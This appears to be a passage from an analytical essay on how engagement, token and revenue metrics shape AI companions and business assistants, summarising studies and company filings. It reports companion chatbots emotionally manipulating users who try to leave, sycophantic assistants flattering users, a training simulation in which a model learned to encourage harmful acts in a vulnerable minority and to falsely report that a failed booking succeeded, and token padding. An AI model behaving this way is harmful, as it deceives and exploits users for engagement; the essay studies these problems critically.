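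If the two insiders are right, Musk was pushing xAI to increase time spent by users in the year before SpaceX reported computing capacity to investors as the operating metric for its AI division. The figures given to investors would then have been a poor guide to what managers were tracking, as they were at Google in 2019.

SpaceX's prospectus warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could bring reputational harm and generate exploitative imagery, as *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reported. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, offered the Post an explanation for why AI companies accept such risks. Discussing the industry's looser rules on images of real people, he said the companies were "trying to demonstrate that their user bases are really growing". He was interpreting their behavior from outside.

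### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues found that users said they were leaving in 12% to 23% of conversations on three companion chatbots, and in more than half of the longest ones. A company that measures session length would like these conversations to continue, even though the user wants to end them.

To see what happens next, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers then checked the 1,200 replies for six kinds of emotional manipulation. The most common was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included begging, hinting at something the user would miss, and refusing to let the user go.

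| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, never used these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that a company's intentions shape how its app behaves. The replies came after only four exchanges, so the researchers took them to be default behavior.

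Although the audit is good evidence of how the apps behave, it reveals little about why. The revenue model does not explain the ranking, because Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five. Chai had also published a method for keeping conversations going. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Users create many of the characters on such apps, so a character who refuses to let someone leave may be following a script that a fan wrote. The companies still decide whether to allow such scripts, but allowing them is different from training a model to beg users to stay.

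The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, choose a farewell message and send it. The chatbot answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies based on those from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app:

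| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

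All five kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The teaser in the second row worked best, and readers were no more inclined to quit over it than over a neutral reply. A company that ran an A/B test on session length would adopt it. If the stated intentions are a fair guide, a company that tested retention would reject the begging and the grabbing but might well keep the teaser. The study did not follow anyone long enough to measure actual retention.

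People stayed for reasons other than greater enjoyment. Curiosity explained the effect of the teaser, and anger explained part of the extra messages that all five tactics produced. When the researchers repeated the teaser test with 1,160 people, those who saw it were more curious than those who got a plain goodbye, but didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, about three-quarters said again that they wanted to go, and many were just being polite to the chatbot.

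Resisting goodbyes adds little time to conversations. Suppose 20 out of every 100 conversations include a goodbye, an app resists 8 of those, and each attempt wins one or two extra messages. The app would gain about a dozen messages per 100 conversations. The two Chai reward models that predicted whether users would keep writing influenced every reply, and they lengthened conversations by 17% and 24% in the thirty-day test. Goodbyes are useful to researchers because the user has stated a wish that the reply can respect or ignore, but most of the difference in how long companions keep people talking must arise earlier in the conversation.

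### When more time means more value

There is a good case for judging a companion by how long people use it. In the invented example, Assistant B was worse than Assistant A because its users needed 56 minutes to get what Assistant A's users got in ten. People use a novel or a game for the experience itself, so finishing sooner is not an improvement. Irvine and colleagues made a similar argument, that a social chatbot exists to be engaging and entertaining. Companions can also benefit their users. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that talking to a companion can relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard.

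This argument works for minutes that people choose to spend. Someone who says goodbye has decided that the next minute is worth more elsewhere. If a teaser keeps them for another 82 seconds, that time raises the average session length like any other, even though the user expected no extra enjoyment from it. So even in entertainment, time spent overstates value by the amount of time an app gains after people have had enough. An app may gain far more time by starting a new storyline just before the user would have left than by pleading after a goodbye, and in that case no farewell message marks when the user would have stopped.

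Dependence also weakens the argument. Repeated use is usually good evidence of value, because people drop a hobby that gives them little. It is weaker evidence if a companion gradually replaces friends, because the user has fewer alternatives to compare it with. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported reactions that resembled grief. They were clearly attached, but people can become attached to a companion whether it helps or traps them, and have long sessions in either case. A small share of companion users also disclose mental health crises, and De Freitas and colleagues report that the chatbots often respond inadequately, so longer conversations can expose those users to more bad advice.

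People can also regret time that they freely chose to spend. Chai's results hint that users make this kind of judgment, since choosing replies that users were unlikely to reject improved retention more than choosing replies that kept them writing. But coming back on day 30 does not prove that someone is glad they did, since people also return to phone games they are trying to give up. Musk at least named the right quantity with "unregretted user-seconds", while "user active seconds" ignores whether users regret the time.

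The argument is weakest for children, because it assumes that users can judge what their own time is worth. Parents routinely make that judgment for a child, and Meta's settlement with the states limits teenagers to two hours a day by default on apps that many of them use purely for fun. These experiments show little about how minors respond to companion chatbots. Irvine and colleagues did not break down their results by age, and the participants in the farewell experiments were adults with an average age of over 40. Even so, some of them found it hard to leave a chatbot after talking to it for 15 minutes.

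## Business assistants: revenue, paid seats and tokens

A company that buys an assistant for its staff wants work done, and it pays for the hours they spend talking to the assistant. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all sell to such companies, and they report figures such as revenue, paid seats and tokens to investors. None of these figures directly measures how much attention employees give the assistant. Paid seats and tokens don't reliably measure work done either, because employees can leave a paid seat unused and an assistant can use more tokens without getting more done.

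Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A thousand tokens are roughly 750 English words. Developers measure use of their models in tokens and often charge business customers by the token.

### What the three companies report

When Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, it told investors its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $14 billion. It also reported how many customers spent more than $100,000 a year. That number had grown sevenfold in a year, according to GIC, the Singaporean fund that led the round.

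Anthropic's prospectus followed in October. The company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the prospectus and its November amendment, counts more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. They provided 74% of revenue, or about $2.2 million each. The profile's closest figure to a user count is about 40 million smaller customers, who averaged about $230. A customer can be one subscriber or a firm with thousands of employees, so this figure isn't comparable with ChatGPT's weekly users.

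Microsoft has changed what it reports for Copilot, its assistant for office work, several times. In October 2025 it gave no sales figure for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid version for businesses, but claimed 150 million monthly users across its "family of Copilots and agents", according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), an advisory firm. In January 2026 it disclosed paid seats (licenses for individual employees) for the first time, reporting 15 million. Foley (2026) calculated that this was 3.3% of 450 million business subscribers. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million seats.

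In October Microsoft gave no new total for paid seats. Chief executive Satya Nadella instead told investors that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He did not say whether this figure covered only paid seats. Twitter and Meta also directed investors to their faster-growing figures, but the missing seat count doesn't show that Copilot's sales had weakened, and Microsoft reported on the same call that growth in Copilot revenue had accelerated.

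Google reports both user numbers and token counts. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in 2026, up 350 million in a year, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Developers using Google's models through its API were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, 40% more than three months earlier. Google's parent, Alphabet, also told investors that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). In 2019, a Google employee had asked for query growth to be removed from a list of company goals in case investors came to expect it.

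### Revenue when the buyer can judge the work

Revenue tracks value best when buyers can tell whether they got what they paid for. A software company can run tests on the code an assistant writes. A firm that uses the same assistant to review contracts may not find a mistake until a dispute two years later, after it has renewed its subscription twice.

Anthropic's third-quarter results are some evidence that customers respond to model quality. Its revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz connected the slowdown to a "rough patch" in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that they reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and adding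 that back would bring growth to about 52%. Mowshowitz also mentioned claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter, so model quality may not explain all of the rest.

Revenue also includes sales a company should not want. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were violating its rules. Those customers were presumably getting something they valued, in some cases at other people's expense.

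Another figure in the prospectus, net revenue retention, sounds like the retention rates that consumer apps track but measures something different. The usual formula is:

net revenue retention = this year's revenue from last year's customers ÷ those customers' revenue last year

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, so its existing customers, as a group, were spending nine times as much as before. The figure can be that high even if many customers leave. If ten customers paid $1,000 each last year, five left, and the other five now pay $18,000 each, net revenue retention is $90,000 ÷ $10,000, or 900%. The figure also doesn't show whether customers gave the assistant nine times as much work or paid nine times as much for the same work.

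### Seats that nobody uses

The person who pays for a seat is usually not the person who uses it. Nadella told investors that IT departments typically fund Copilot subscriptions for everyone in the organization. A large contract therefore shows that the buyer expected Copilot to be useful, or got a good price for it in a bundle with other software, but not that employees opened it. Until renewal, unused seats are the most profitable because they bring in the full fee and use no computing power.

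Microsoft does track use, and told investors in July that customers were reaching "high usage" within days of deployment instead of months. It defined this as monthly active use above 80% across a customer's users, which is a low threshold for an assistant meant for daily work. A firm with 1,000 seats would qualify if just over 800 employees each asked Copilot one question a month, although only about 36 people would use it on an average working day. Microsoft also made claims that suggest heavier use. It said that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year, and that average weekly engagement was similar to that of Outlook and Teams, its email and meeting programs. The increase in conversations could mean that employees were bringing Copilot more tasks, or that they were asking again when the first answer was poor.

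Some buyers have better evidence of an assistant's value than how much it is used. Microsoft reported that England's National Health Service was giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial in which it saved them an average of 43 minutes a day. Time saved was the right thing to ask about, but Microsoft didn't explain on the call how the trial measured it. If employees estimated it themselves, the true saving could be quite different.

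At LinkedIn, a Microsoft subsidiary, the preferred figure depends on who pays. In October Nadella reported, as good news, that recruiters who used its AI hiring assistant reviewed 83% fewer profiles to find a qualified candidate. Recruiters' employers pay for that result. A little later he reported that the time members spent viewing content in the LinkedIn feed, which carries advertising, had risen by 15%.

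### One task in 5,000 tokens or 50,000

Token use rises when an assistant does more work, but also when it writes long answers, reasons at length about an easy question or fails and tries again. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers usually charge for those tokens too. Agents, which carry out a task in many steps, use still more because they call the model repeatedly as they read files, edit them and run tests.

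Suppose an employee gives an assistant 100 identical tasks a month. One version of the assistant uses 5,000 output tokens per task, and another uses 50,000 to reach the same result. The provider charges $20 per million output tokens, Anthropic's price for Opus 5.5. The example leaves out the charge for text the model reads and assumes that producing a million tokens costs the provider $8.

| In one month | 5,000 tokens per task | 50,000 tokens per task |
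|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 100 | 100 |
| Active users | 1 | 1 |
| Paid seats | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens | 500,000 | 5 million |
| Revenue if the customer pays per token | $10 | $100 |
| Computing cost | $4 | $40 |
| Profit if the customer pays per token | $6 | $60 |
| Profit on a flat $20 plan | $16 | −$20 |

Both versions have the same number of users and seats, but the wasteful one has ten times the token volume, usage-based revenue and profit. A provider that reported tokens to investors could announce tenfold growth even if its assistant solved no more tasks than before.

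Consumption, the kind of revenue that rises in this example, made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the other 21%, according to Sacra. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* told investors that customers were using more tokens per task and that the extra cost "flows into Anthropic". The analyst was describing agents that complete more steps, which may well be worth the money, but a padded answer would raise Anthropic's revenue in the same way.

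Anthropic also charges directly for session length in one product. Customers who run agents on its servers pay $0.08 for each hour that a session is active, on top of the charge for tokens. The hourly fee is small, equal to the price of 4,000 output tokens from Opus 5.5.

Google's growth in tokens is just as ambiguous. A 40% increase could mean that developers ran 40% more tasks of the same size, or that they ran the same number of tasks but each used 40% more tokens because it needed more reasoning. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models and ranks them by tokens processed, cautions that token volume doesn't directly equate to requests, users or spending.

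### Pressure against padding

Flat-rate plans discourage padding, since the company with the wasteful assistant in the example loses $20 a month on each subscriber. Tiered plans discourage it less, because a subscriber whose assistant wastes tokens reaches the limit sooner and may upgrade. Claude's individual plans, for instance, cost $20, $100 or $200 a month depending on how much use they allow.

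Flat pricing can also lead a provider to economize too much, because it saves money when the assistant gives up early or a cheaper, weaker model handles the question. Nadella reported that 90% of Copilot queries used an "auto mode" that selects a model for each task, balancing quality, speed and cost. Under a subscription, Microsoft pays the cost of answering each query, but the employee is affected if quality suffers. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, pointed out that Anthropic's prospectus lists changing usage limits among its risks. If limits tighten, a business that has built its work around an assistant can get less use of it for the same fee.

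Scarce computing power also discourages waste, but only when the provider's revenue depends on what customers will pay for a solved task. Suppose a provider can produce only 50 million tokens in an hour. At $20 per million tokens, it earns $1,000 whether those tokens solve 10,000 tasks efficiently or 1,000 wastefully. But if customers will pay up to $0.50 per solved task, the efficient provider can earn as much as $5,000 from the same hour, and the wasteful one only $500.

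Computing power was scarce for both Microsoft and Anthropic in 2026. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that demand still exceeded supply, and that efficiency gains had let the company allocate more capacity to Foundry, its platform for customers who build their own AI systems. Nadella described all of this capacity as one pool, so when Copilot wastes computing power on a subscriber, Microsoft can't sell that power to somebody else. Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power in the third quarter, and said this was the main reason its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

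Competition helps discourage needlessly long answers if customers compare the price of a completed task. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, two and a half times the price of Opus 5.5. Counting only output tokens, Fable is still cheaper for any task it can finish with fewer than 40% of the tokens Opus would use. A customer who compared only token prices would miss this, and a provider could win that customer with a low token price and make up the difference with longer answers.

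Software that chooses among models can make the comparison for the customer. If it measures cost per task, it would send less work to a model that pads its answers. Nadella said users of coding agents should want Anthropic and OpenAI to compete for every task instead of once a quarter. Microsoft says its Copilot Fusion, which divides programming work among several companies' models, delivers results at up to 77% lower cost. That figure is the best case, and Microsoft has an interest in making other companies' models interchangeable.

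### When the meter starts by default

Microsoft is moving part of its business from flat fees toward metered use. Its subsidiary GitHub, where programmers store and share code, introduced usage-based billing for its coding assistant in the quarter that ended in June. By October, customers' use of credits for agent features had more than doubled. Brad Reback, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, said on the October call that the change had "unlocked a ton of revenue growth", and asked how much effort it would take to get the "meters spinning" for office users as well.

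Reback was asking for more consumption, without mentioning what customers would get from it. Nadella answered that coding would move faster because programmers were used to paying this way. He added that he did not want customers to buy too much and feel that they were "token maxing", because that "doesn't serve anybody's purpose". Millward (2026) explains in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the term means maximizing token use in ways that hurt performance. An employer could cause this by ranking its staff by how many tokens they use, since the easiest way to move up would be to give an agent pointless work. Nadella gave no example of a customer that had done so.

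From December 1, 2026, Microsoft turns on usage-based billing by default for eligible services under Copilot Business, the version for firms with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, and the resellers who manage these accounts can change it or set it to zero. The limit protects a firm from a runaway bill. But people often leave default settings alone, so having usage-based billing on from the start will probably raise consumption even if nobody decides that the extra use is worthwhile. A firm with 300 employees is also less likely than a bank to have someone who checks AI spending each week.

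The figure shown to investors and the product decision, the first and third steps, are better documented in this case than in most. Microsoft reports growth in metered use, an analyst, Reback, asked for more of it, and Microsoft turned on metered use by default. There is no evidence of what target Microsoft's product teams had to meet, or that Copilot's answers became longer. Microsoft was already preparing the default before Reback asked his question, so the question can't have caused it.

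Larger customers seem to watch costs closely. Nadella told investors that businesses were asking whether they could control their costs and rely on the systems they built, and cared less about the latest "shiny object". He said Unilever, the consumer goods company, had replaced one of the models in its automated ordering system with a Microsoft model trained on records of the system's own work. These anecdotes come from a seller, but they fit Anthropic's accounts. Five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and a customer that spends more than a billion dollars has good reason to track how many tokens it uses.

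### Measured changes in cost per task

If usage-based pricing had led Anthropic to pad Claude's work, the cost of a task should have risen. Anthropic reported the opposite in its prospectus. Opus 5.5 reduced customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, the model before it. This cost is the product of two things:

cost per task = tokens per task × price per token

If the price per token had fallen by 20%, for instance, tokens per task would have had to fall by 25% to produce a 40% saving. Anthropic's sentence doesn't separate the two effects, so the saving could come entirely from lower prices. It also doesn't identify the tasks, and a model can become much cheaper on routine programming without becoming cheaper on anything else.

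Microsoft reported in July that its MAI-Code-1-Flash model used 10% fewer tokens in the median case on GitHub Copilot, and that programmers accepted more of the code it wrote. It didn't name the model used for comparison. Reporting both results is still useful, because a drop in tokens alone could mean that the model was stopping before it had finished the task, and the higher acceptance rate suggests that the shorter work was also better.

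Both companies chose which figures to publish and had an interest in looking good, but the figures are still evidence against the idea that metered pricing inevitably produces longer answers. A lower cost per task needn't reduce total revenue, because customers may bring tasks that were too expensive before. In the invented example, the efficient version would need ten times as many tasks to match the wasteful version's revenue. Anthropic's revenue kept growing while it cut prices, but the growth had many causes, and a company whose growth had stalled might find it harder to accept selling fewer tokens.

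### What Anthropic says about engagement

Of the three companies, Anthropic has made the strongest public statements about engagement. After OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign in February 2026 and pledged to keep Claude free of ads. It said ads would give it a reason to optimize for how long people use Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful exchange might be short. A month earlier, Anthropic had published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. In it, the company wrote that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about the user's wellbeing is.

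The figures that Anthropic gives investors are consistent with this. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue comes from metered use and subscriptions, with no ad tier or sponsored answers. Anthropic therefore has less to gain from idle conversation than MiniMax or Meta, but it also gives up less by rejecting engagement, because it has never sold attention. OpenAI gave up more when it said in August 2025 that it cared less about time spent, if only because most ChatGPT users pay nothing and advertising was a likely way to earn money from them.

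Anthropic's internal targets are not public, and no documents like Google's emails or the memo on daily users at OpenAI have come out, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's product teams track how many users return each day. They may have good reasons to, since subscribers who stop using Claude will cancel. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging its chat assistant with Cowork, its agent for office work, so that users can go from a simple question to a long task in the same conversation. That could save people trouble, as OpenAI's planned superapp might, and it will also raise the number of tokens they use.

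The constitution is better evidence about training than an advertisement because Anthropic uses it to shape the model, but it is still a statement of intent. Meta published a comparison of versions trained with and without a reward for hearts, but Anthropic has not published a similar comparison for its instruction on engagement.

The statements also leave out the incentive that matters most in Anthropic's own business, which is that it can profit when its models use more tokens than a task needs. A company can sincerely avoid keeping people in conversation and still profit when an agent working alone uses 50,000 tokens on a job that needed 5,000. The customer may only see the bill. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its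 conduct affects. This legally allows its directors to accept lower revenue for the sake of customers, but it doesn't specify how many tokens a task should take.

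## Do people return to the assistant that helps them most?

Companies that defend usage figures tend to argue that people come back to whatever helps them. OpenAI has made this argument about daily return, and Meta and Netflix have made it about time spent. If they are right, a target for daily users mostly rewards helping people. Usage figures are misleading only where what brings people back differs from what helps them. To find such cases, researchers have to measure both whether people return (or want to) and whether they are better off. Several recent experiments on personal advice, companionship and schoolwork have measured both, at least roughly.

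### Advice about a quarrel

People who ask for advice about a quarrel often hope to hear that they were right, so the most welcome answer may not be the most useful one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version that affirmed what they had done or to one that disapproved of it:

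| Participants' ratings | Affirming version compared with disapproving version |
|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | −10% |

Nobody established who had been at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the discussion site Reddit, where users had judged the person in that position to be in the wrong. Affirming replies made participants 62% surer that they were right and 28% less willing to make amends in one experiment, and 43% surer and 21% less willing in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized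 or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

The evidence about returning is weaker. After a single exchange, participants rated how likely they were to use the assistant again, but the researchers did not check whether they did. The disapproving assistant used for comparison was also unusually harsh. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) quoted its instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People who preferred the flattering assistant to this one might still prefer a balanced assistant to both.

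### When a neutral assistant is an option

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled assistants, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming assistant, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

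By their own account, many users chose the flattering assistant for reasons other than better advice, though 45% chose one of the other two.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had twelve conversations with one of the three assistants. The conversations covered topics where flattery could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. By the end, people with the affirming assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was small, and they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group.

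The trial also provides a rough test of whether people actually return. About 84% of the people with an assistant completed all twelve sessions, with no significant difference between the three versions. If flattery strongly encouraged people to return, more of those with the affirming version should have finished. But everyone who finished received a $10 bonus, which may have kept people coming back regardless of what they thought of their assistant.

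More flattery does not always make an assistant more appealing. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of opinion discussions, found that participants' average satisfaction was 4.41 out of 5 with the default assistant and 3.76 with an objective one. The default was already fairly sycophantic, but it also scored higher than two versions that the researchers had deliberately made sycophantic. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) similarly found that trust did not rise steadily as replies went from critical to extremely flattering. A company that selected models for user satisfaction would therefore probably end up with moderate flattery, which users are less likely to complain about than the kind that got HH withdrawn.

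### Liking an assistant less and wanting it more

A one- or two-week A/B test can't show whether the appeal of a warm, flattering assistant lasts. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user, at several strengths.

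After the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of these versions and come to like the cooler ones more. They never found the relationship-seeking versions noticeably more helpful. Even so, people who used them felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and became nearly 6 points more interested in having an AI companion, though their emotional and social health was no better.

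Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting more of it. Kirk and colleagues found that both rose for 45% of participants, while 23% came to want the chatbot more but like it less. They estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would develop this second pattern.

Measuring return rates over a longer period would only partly correct a misleading figure. It would detect people who stop coming because the chatbot no longer appeals to them, but it would still count people who want the chatbot more and enjoy it less as successes. The trial can't show how often such people would return on their own, because the researchers set the schedule.

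### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. At the end, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialized less, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and showed more signs of problematic use.

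These results do not show that heavy use caused the problems, because the researchers randomized the format and topic but let people decide how long to talk. If lonely people chose to talk more, heavier users would be lonelier even if the chatbot had no effect on loneliness. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which removes much of this problem but does not account for what happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

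The trial had no control group that went without a chatbot, and even its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Participants received $100 for completing the trial, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), so their daily visits aren't evidence that they found ChatGPT helpful.

The randomized part of the trial gives better evidence about cause. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than those who typed. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text. So a feature can increase the time people spend without making each minute worse for them. But because the voice also lengthened conversations, comparing people with equal time leaves out any harm from the extra minutes.

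Longer studies also have difficulty establishing cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the researchers could observe how much participants used the app but not control it.

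Other experiments are more favorable to companions or find no effect. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot and, on most days, less lonely than a control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, possibly because daily check-ins felt caring. The analysis covered only people who completed all seven days. In a three-week trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

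The randomized evidence suggests that a few weeks with a chatbot does little to help or harm the average person's well-being. Some of the link between heavy use and loneliness probably exists because lonely people seek out chatbots. Whatever the reason for the link, if the heaviest users are the loneliest and three or four weeks of conversation leaves them about as lonely as before, their frequent use reflects their need for company rather than how much the chatbot has helped them.

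### Models that learned whom to flatter

In the earlier invented example, a flattering version of an assistant raised daily return entirely through the 4% of users who mainly wanted validation. An assistant could get the same increase by flattering only those users. In 2024 Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can produce such an assistant, at least in a simulation. The training repeated three steps:

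1. A small model, Llama 3 8B, answered users whose reactions another language model simulated.
2. The researchers labeled the conversations with especially good or bad reactions as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. They trained the model to produce more answers like the first kind and fewer like the second, and then collected new conversations.

In one setting, users talked to the assistant as they would to a therapist. Some of them wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users reacted this way, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. In another setting, the assistant used a booking tool that failed, and users couldn't see the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

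This kind of behavior is hard to find. If 2% of users receive harmful answers, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations will see about two that contain harmful answers. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The simulation made targeting easier than it would be in practice. Williams and colleagues gave the susceptible users backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, whereas real people give less obvious clues. The model is also very weak by current standards. A more capable one could probably detect subtler clues, but companies now have better tests too. The experiment shows that user feedback can reward treating a small group differently. It provides no evidence that any company's assistant has learned to do this, and Meta's study of training on heart reactions reported only average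 effects.

### Tutors and test scores

Schools offer a better test of usefulness because an exam measures what students learned separately from how much they used or liked a tutor. Two randomized trials from 2026 had very different results.

The better result came from Sierra Leone, where teachers in half of 48 mathematics classes built lessons around Gemini's tutoring mode for eight weeks. The trial enrolled 1,763 students, and an outside organization wrote the tests. According to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), classes with the tutor gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

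Google also reported that students gained 0.016 standard deviations more for each extra hour they used the tutor. This figure appears to be the average gain divided by the average hours of use, since 0.258 divided by about 15 hours is 0.017. It therefore does not establish that students who used the tutor for 20 hours learned more than those who used it for ten. Teachers also decided when classes used the tutor, so the hours are little evidence of whether students would have chosen to come back.

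Students had more choice in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026). Students in remedial mathematics practiced on the learning site Khan Academy and could ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. According to the abstract, this was similar to the gains from Khan Academy without AI, possibly because students seldom used the tutor and rarely discussed mathematics with it in any depth. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasized the larger gain of 0.14 for a full year of active participation in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That figure covers the whole program, so it isn't evidence that the tutor helped.

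The researchers had set Khanmigo to coach students instead of giving them answers. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology can already tutor students who are motivated to learn from it, but that most students use it differently. In another study, reported by LA School Report, students used an AI tutor for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. They were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

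Gemini also held back answers in Sierra Leone, where 76% of its messages asked guiding questions and only 2% gave solutions. The difference may be that a teacher there had planned the lesson and students worked through it in pairs. A tutor that makes students think may help them only if someone makes sure they use it. A company that judged tutors by how often students chose to come back would probably favor one that did students' homework.

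### What people would need to be paid to give up AI

Economists estimate the value of free products by asking how much people would have to be paid to go without them. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked each of about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, the researchers estimated that users would need $124.50 on average, with a median of about $11.40.

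A minority of users who value AI very highly explains most of the gap. About 12% refused even $500. If each of them counts as needing exactly $500, they alone contribute $60 to the average.

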